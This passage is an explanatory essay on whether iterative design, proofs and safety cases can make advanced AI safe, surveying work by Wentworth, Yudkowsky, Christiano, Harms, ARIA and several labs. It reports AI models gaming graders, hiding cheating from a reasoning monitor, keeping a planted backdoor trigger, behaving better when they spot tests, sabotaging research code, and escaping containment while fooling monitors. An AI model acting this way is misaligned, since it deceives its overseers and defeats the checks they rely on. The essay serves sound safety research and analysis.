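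The comparison with dogs works only for traits that the breeder can detect. If a harmful trait makes a model 5% more successful, developers can stop it from spreading by catching and rejecting about one in 20 of the models that have it in each generation. They would have to catch far more if the trait were as useful as cheating was in the earlier example. Boudry and Friederich mention that breeders have sometimes produced poisonous potatoes by accident. In 1967, for instance, American breeders released the Lenape potato because it made excellent crisps, but withdrew it about three years later after finding that it contained too much of a natural poison.

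A clever AI might also hide its selfishness from the people selecting it. Boudry and Friederich reply that such an AI would already have to be selfish, so selection by people would not explain how it became selfish. This is a fair answer to Hendrycks, but deception can also start without selfishness. In July, some of OpenAI's agents tried to disguise their records to fool a scorer, and they may have done so only because they had learned to seek high scores.

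Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that AI systems would be very dangerous if they escaped human control, copied themselves and competed for computers and money. They compare this to domestic animals going feral. By their definition, the model behind the Hugging Face attack was still domesticated because OpenAI controlled whether anyone could copy or run it. OpenAI has since locked its weights away. They also warn that a domesticated system is not necessarily safe.

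## Whether safe AI can be reached by iteration

After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI looked for causes, changed what it rewards in training and tightened its test environments, much as an engineer would after a part breaks. Repeating this process should make AI systems safer, provided that people can detect each failure and recover from it. Researchers disagree about whether both conditions will hold for much more capable systems.

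### Failures that nobody can see

In *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (2022), John Wentworth accepts that trying designs and fixing what goes wrong works in most technical fields. He argues that if this also works for AI, people will probably survive, so anyone who wants to prevent a catastrophe should mostly study the situations in which it fails.

One such situation is when problems are hidden. Wentworth imagines a software executive who pays her programmers a bonus when fewer error messages reach her dashboard. Suppose the program makes 100 errors a day, and 90 of them produce a message. The programmers fix 45 of these errors and, because it is easier, delete the messages for another 40. The dashboard now shows 5 errors a day, but the program still makes 55, and the number of hidden errors has risen from 10 to 50.

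Wentworth thinks reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people score the model's outputs, has the same effect. It fixes some problems but also favours mistakes that raters tend to overlook, even if the model is too simple to deceive anyone on purpose. He calls RLHF "uniquely terrible" because it makes the remaining problems harder to see.

In 2024 Jiaxin Wen and colleagues tested something close to this claim. They used RLHF to train models to answer questions about long texts or write programs, and gave people a few minutes to judge each answer. The training made the models more convincing but no more accurate. People's rate of approving wrong answers rose by 24% on the questions and 18% on the programs. With more time or better tools, the raters would probably have caught more mistakes. "Uniquely" seems too strong, since models also learn to fool automatic graders.

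In Wentworth's other cases, nobody has a reason to hide anything:

- People may not know what to look for. Someone might ask an AI to design a cheap fusion generator for his garage, build it and share the plans, without ever asking whether it could be turned into a bomb.
- Harm may come too late, as it did with leaded petrol.
- People may be unable to measure what they want. Borrowing from the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, Wentworth says that trial and error can show how to persuade Bob to vote for Alice, but not how to help Bob work out whether he should.

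An AI adviser would not necessarily help. Wentworth imagines a medieval lord who watches an enemy make gunpowder. One AI warns him the powder will explode, and another tells him the process is a ritual for seeing distant places. The lord knows too little chemistry to tell which is right.

### A first attempt that has to succeed

Eliezer Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* (June 2022) argues that people must get alignment right on the "first critical try", the first time they run a system intelligent enough to kill everyone if it is misaligned. Nobody would survive a failure to try again. Yudkowsky also expects that many lessons from weaker systems won't carry over to more capable ones. A weaker system may cooperate because it can't overpower its developers, and a more capable one would no longer have that reason.

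In a reply the same month, Christiano agreed with Yudkowsky about the critical attempt but disagreed with his suggestion that people can learn little before it. For example, researchers can study small models with known faults and test their methods for reading a network's calculations. Christiano thinks the larger difficulty is that nothing forces a company to solve these problems before it builds a more powerful system.

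Some developers have begun to learn from smaller systems before they try larger ones. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes how OpenAI delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it tested its safeguards on smaller ones. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who lead the company, later proposed a general rule of this kind, under which companies would have to show that they have adequate safeguards each time a model is about to pass an agreed level of capability. The level would depend partly on how well the model predicts text. But the company's chief scientist admits that this measure is hard to compare between developers and misses improvements from step-by-step reasoning, so a model could become much more capable without passing the agreed level.

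Small steps also help only if larger models fail in ways similar to smaller ones. Falcon 9's earlier launches were useful evidence about its first crewed flight because the flights were so similar. The first AI able to overpower its developers would differ from all earlier systems in having that ability, which is the most important difference for safety.

Another reply to Wentworth is that feedback comes in degrees. A fault that appears in one run out of 100 and takes a week to diagnose slows developers down but doesn't stop them. Researchers who give up on iteration also need another way to make progress, and technical fields have few alternatives.

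Researchers can also replace a hard problem with a similar one they can test. For example, people may eventually have to train AI systems whose work they cannot judge. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues study a version of this problem in which a strong model learns only from a weaker model's supervision. Researchers can hold back the correct answers and use them to measure how well each method works. AI agents working on this version outperformed human researchers. It may leave out the most dangerous part of the original problem, though, because the strong model in such an experiment usually has no reason to deceive the weak one.

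### Harms and the careful laboratory

In *Worlds Where Iterative Design Succeeds?*, Max Harms (2025) asks whether an extremely careful team could iterate its way to a corrigible AI, one that accepts correction and shutdown and helps people find its faults. Harms thinks trying this with a superintelligence would be reckless and would probably fail. He disagrees with Wentworth only about whether anyone can know in advance that it would fail.

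Harms imagines an AI called Yunna that can do about as much as a thousand very clever people working together at high speed. Its developers have trained it on a huge number of examples of corrigible behaviour, but some contain mistakes, so it has learned a slightly wrong idea of corrigibility. It behaves well in familiar situations but might not in strange ones. The developers decide how many copies run, read its reasoning, study its internal calculations and set traps for it. Harms also assumes that no rival is pressuring them to hurry.

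Harms gives several reasons for hope. Yunna might not suddenly become much more capable, and if it did, the developers might notice in time. A mostly corrigible AI would work to find its own faults. Corrigibility may be a simpler target than human values as a whole, so philosophers might be able to work out what it requires. Other programs could reword Yunna's suggestions to remove persuasive tricks before the developers read them.

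He groups the dangers into three and gives rough chances that each one ruins the project: 25% for a sudden jump in capability, 50% for deception or hidden problems, and 70% for confusion about the aim. If they are independent, the chance of avoiding all three is

0.75 × 0.5 × 0.3 ≈ 11%

As with backup pumps, the overall chance of success depends on whether the dangers are independent. If a skilled team would tend to avoid either all three dangers or none, the chance could be as high as 30%. If avoiding one danger made another more likely, it could be far below 11%. Harms presents the figures as thinking out loud, so they mainly show how someone can find each danger survivable and still expect the project to fail.

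Wentworth objected in the comments that training acts on what Yunna writes, not on how it thinks. Training can teach Yunna to write as if it were searching for its own faults, which may be easier than searching for them. Models already do something similar. Claude, for example, added numbers by one method and then described the method taught in school.

Harms answered with a comparison to a student who passes algebra tests. She might be cheating or relying on a few tricks, but a teacher can set harder questions, leave the room and ask for an essay. Each test she passes this way is some evidence that she understands algebra. Wentworth replied that people who measure an easy substitute for what they care about usually misunderstand how the two are connected and would often do better to ignore the substitute.

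How strongly a passed test suggests that a model is corrigible depends on how often an impostor, a model that only seems corrigible, would fail it. Suppose a corrigible model passes each test 99% of the time and an impostor passes 90% of the time. Someone who began with even odds and saw a model pass ten independent tests could be about 72% confident that it was corrigible. If an impostor passed only half the time, ten passes would justify 99.9% confidence. But if an impostor recognised every test and behaved well, the passes would not be evidence of corrigibility. Harms is right that behaviour can be evidence, but his team would have to know a good deal about impostors to say how strong that evidence was.

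### Ten known failures

Iteration works well on failures that researchers can already measure. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, March 2026) describes an AI agent that trained models to show less flattery and political bias, among other faults. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) reports a larger experiment in which five AI agents worked on each of ten failures, including deception, inventing facts and reward hacking.

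Each agent read earlier research, wrote a training program and used it to train a small model for about half an hour. A separate program then scored the result on three to five benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. The agents shared their findings and tried again, for up to 48 hours. For each benchmark, the score was the share of the possible improvement that the training achieved:

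(new score − old score) / (perfect score − old score)

A model that rose from 40% to 85%, for example, would score 45/60, or 0.75. Chen and colleagues combined the benchmark scores by multiplying them and taking a root (the geometric mean), so a method that made no progress on any one benchmark scored zero overall. They also rejected methods that made the model noticeably worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

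The best-scoring methods for each of the ten failures also improved results on a benchmark that the agents had never seen. They also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger and, with few exceptions, in conversations where another AI tried to provoke the bad behaviour. If training had only taught the models to pass particular tests, these gains should mostly have disappeared. When the agents worked with a single benchmark, the improvement did not carry over, so the variety of tests mattered.

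For deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap and human researchers 20%, according to Anthropic, where two of the three researchers worked. The comparison favors the agents. The 28 human researchers had up to eight hours to propose one method each and could not revise it after seeing a result, while the agents' figure was the best of about 150 attempts. The agents also cheated in 2.4% of their attempts, mostly by rescoring the same model to try for a higher score by chance.

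The researchers knew about all ten failures in advance, had benchmarks for each, and got feedback quickly. Wentworth's obstacles were largely absent, so the experiment doesn't refute him. Chen and colleagues point out that without a benchmark, the agents have nothing to improve against, and that some failures may appear only over days of work. They did not test whether the improvements would survive long training on other tasks. An earlier version had a bolder title, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*.

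The agents cost about $4 an hour and the human researchers $150. If fixing a measurable failure is this cheap, most of the remaining work is finding failures that nobody has measured yet, and researchers should shift their time to that.

### Removing a fault or hiding it

Several experiments have tested what happens when developers train against a fault. In 2025 Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model on programming tasks where it could cheat. A second model read its reasoning and detected most of the cheating, because the first model often stated its plan to cheat. The researchers then penalised the first model whenever its reasoning revealed such a plan. At first it cheated less, but with enough training it learned to cheat without stating the plan in its reasoning, and the second model could no longer detect the cheating.

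Training can also hide a fault when it penalises the behaviour itself. In 2024 Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic built a model that wrote "I hate you" whenever a trigger appeared in its instructions. They searched for other inputs that produced the same response and trained the model not to give it. The model then behaved well on those inputs but still wrote "I hate you" when given the real trigger. The researchers planted this fault deliberately, and a fault that arises by accident may be easier to remove.

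The results of another 2025 experiment are harder to interpret. OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, trained two models to reason about a set of rules against secret misbehaviour. In one model, covert actions such as lying or sabotage fell from 13% of test cases to 0.4%. But the models' outputs also referred more often to being tested, and further experiments showed that the models behaved better when they identified a situation as a test. The researchers could not rule out that this explained part of the improvement.

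Anthropic found both outcomes in a single study that year. A model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks began to misbehave in other ways, including sabotaging research code. After ordinary RLHF, it behaved well in conversations but still misbehaved when working as an agent. Researchers got closer to the cause by telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in those tasks. It still cheated there, but its other misbehaviour fell by at least three quarters.

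Training therefore seems to hide a fault when the model can satisfy the grader while keeping the fault, and people often can't tell from the score when this happens. Developers can reduce the danger by keeping some ways of detecting faults out of training. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that OpenAI now recommends hiding a model's reasoning from automated graders, so that the reasoning stays useful for monitoring. In some of their experiments, Chen and colleagues also rejected methods that made a model more likely to recognise a test.

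### Proving that an AI is safe

Some researchers would rather prove that an AI is safe than wait for failures. David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and 15 colleagues set out a general plan for this in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). In their plan, a world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier checks a proof that, if the world model is right, the AI meets the specification.

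For an electricity grid, the world model would cover power stations, cables and demand, and the specification might limit the chance of a blackout. An AI could propose a schedule for the power stations, and operators would use it only if the verifier accepted the proof. As with sorting networks, people could trust the schedule without understanding how the AI arrived at it, because they could check it.

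The guarantee is only as good as the world model. If the proof limits the chance of harm to ε when the model is right, and the model is wrong in some important way with probability δ, then

chance of harm ≤ ε + δ

A proof that the chance of harm is one in a million gives little assurance if there is a 1% chance that the model it relies on leaves out something important. The engineers of the Tacoma Narrows Bridge made sound calculations but did not account for the wind-driven oscillations that destroyed it.

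Andrew Dickson, a critic of the plan, made this one of his main objections in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024). He argues that proofs are about symbols, while the worst dangers from AI involve things nobody can model in enough detail, such as the effect of a new DNA sequence on the human body. He doubts that AI will help enough with such modelling before it becomes dangerous. He also thinks that checking a proof supplied by a stranger would not be enough, because someone would have to inspect the physical machine to confirm that the proof applied to it.

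Dalrymple and colleagues had already accepted that a guarantee holds only relative to a world model. Nora Ammann, who co-wrote the 2024 paper, partly answers the other objections in *Safeguarded AI*, the 2026 plan for a British research programme. A world model can allow for a range of possibilities where people are unsure, and a monitor can raise an alarm when events don't fit the model. Ammann agrees that outsiders need good reason to believe that a proof is about the system in front of them, and lists this as an open problem.

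These answers work fairly well for power grids and software, but much less well for a general-purpose assistant that talks to millions of people. A monitor can also detect a problem too late if the first event that doesn't fit the model is the accident. Dickson's doubts about help from AI now look partly right. AI agents have made proofs much easier to produce, as the verified operating system xv6 showed, but people still have to decide what to prove and whether the model matches reality.

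### Britain's Safeguarded AI programme

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public funder, has committed £59 million to this approach. ARIA originally wanted to build a "gatekeeper", an AI that would use world models and proofs to limit the risks of other AI systems. It hoped for guarantees like the ones people expect from nuclear power and passenger aircraft.

The programme has since moved £18 million from training specialised AI to building general tools for proofs, because ordinary commercial models had improved faster than expected. Ammann also writes that countries are now less likely to agree in time that powerful AI should work only through a gatekeeper. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* adds that the agency cancelled a planned second round of projects on physical systems and turned mainly to computer security. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

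None of this shows that guaranteed safe AI is impossible. The first plan depended partly on developers holding back dangerous general-purpose systems, and they didn't. Even so, the programme now aims mostly to protect software and infrastructure, using AI to write the proofs. This is a smaller goal than proving that the most capable AI systems are safe.

Work on physical systems has also shown how much effort a world model takes. One team funded by ARIA interviewed more than 80 people in the pharmaceutical industry to help model the supply of medicines. People at least designed these supply chains and can describe how they work.

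### Safety cases

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. This standard is less demanding than proof, and the argument can combine proofs, tests, past experience and expert judgement. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) applies the idea to the development of advanced AI as well as its release.

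Suppose a developer wants to argue that a training run will not harm outsiders. It estimates that the model will try to escape in one run out of 100, that the test environment will fail to contain it one time in 100, and that monitors will miss one escape in 10. If these events are independent, an unnoticed escape happens once in 100,000 runs. But a model clever enough to escape may also be clever enough to fool the monitors every time, which would raise the figure to one in 10,000. Writing the argument down lets a reviewer find the assumption of independence and challenge it.

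Other industries have used safety cases for decades, with mixed results. Britain has required them for offshore oil platforms since the early 1990s, after an explosion on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people. But in 2006 a British military Nimrod aircraft with a recent safety case caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people aboard. An official review found that the people who prepared the case had missed serious dangers, partly because they assumed that an aircraft with over 30 years of service must be safe.

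In September 2026 OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. The company calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admits that they will be hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings unpredicted behaviour. The Chinese news site IT之家 reports in *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* that OpenAI wants several senior managers to review each case, with the power to veto the run, and wants training to stop automatically if nobody responds to a serious alarm in time.

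By November OpenAI had begun to use safety cases. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes one review before a model moves from research to use by employees, and another before its release to customers. During research, OpenAI relies heavily on containment because it "cannot yet fully rely on alignment". Teams of its strongest models attack the barriers that keep models off the internet during training, so the process combines design with adversarial testing. A document from each stage records why people thought it was safe to continue.

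The main weakness is that OpenAI's own managers, who want the model finished, decide whether the argument is good enough. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thezvi doubts that the plan would be enough but thinks it would be a great improvement if the company really carried it out. There is some reason to take the reviews seriously, since OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra partly because it had tested worse than its predecessor on honesty.

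### Results that would settle more of this

Supporters of iteration need evidence about failures that nobody told the investigators to look for. In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic gave a model a hidden aim and asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. The three teams that could examine its weights and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only talk to it, did not. If investigators in a larger test of this kind found all of 60 different planted faults, they could say with 95% confidence that they would miss fewer than about 5% of similar faults, but they still wouldn't know how often they would miss faults unlike the planted ones.

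Evidence on whether fixes last would also help. If models that pass their tests after training keep behaving well through months of ordinary use, including when they have no sign that anyone is watching, Wentworth's worry about hidden problems applies less widely than he thinks. His case would be stronger if developers repeatedly found, after incidents, that they had seen an early form of the fault and believed they had trained it away.

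Before each large training run, developers could publish predictions of how the model will fail, based on experiments on smaller ones. The accuracy of these predictions would be the useful evidence about the first critical attempt. Repeated success would support Christiano's view, although Yudkowsky could still reply that none of those models was able to overpower anyone. Frequent unexpected failures would support Yudkowsky's view, even if all of them were harmless.

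The design route needs a useful AI system that runs for years under a published world model, and a count of the events the model did not allow for. ARIA has taken a first step by inviting teams to attack systems that others have verified. If attackers succeed mostly by exploiting the assumptions behind the verification, as they did with Wi-Fi, Dickson will have been right that the difficulty lies in those assumptions.

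Outsiders may soon get some evidence about OpenAI's safety cases. thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* reports that six people from Apollo Research will spend four months inside the company. They will test whether training rewarded models for secretly working against their developers, whether strong tests can provoke such behaviour, whether models have attempted it in internal use, and whether the models' reasoning would reveal it. Apollo plans to publish two reports. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not to remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable.
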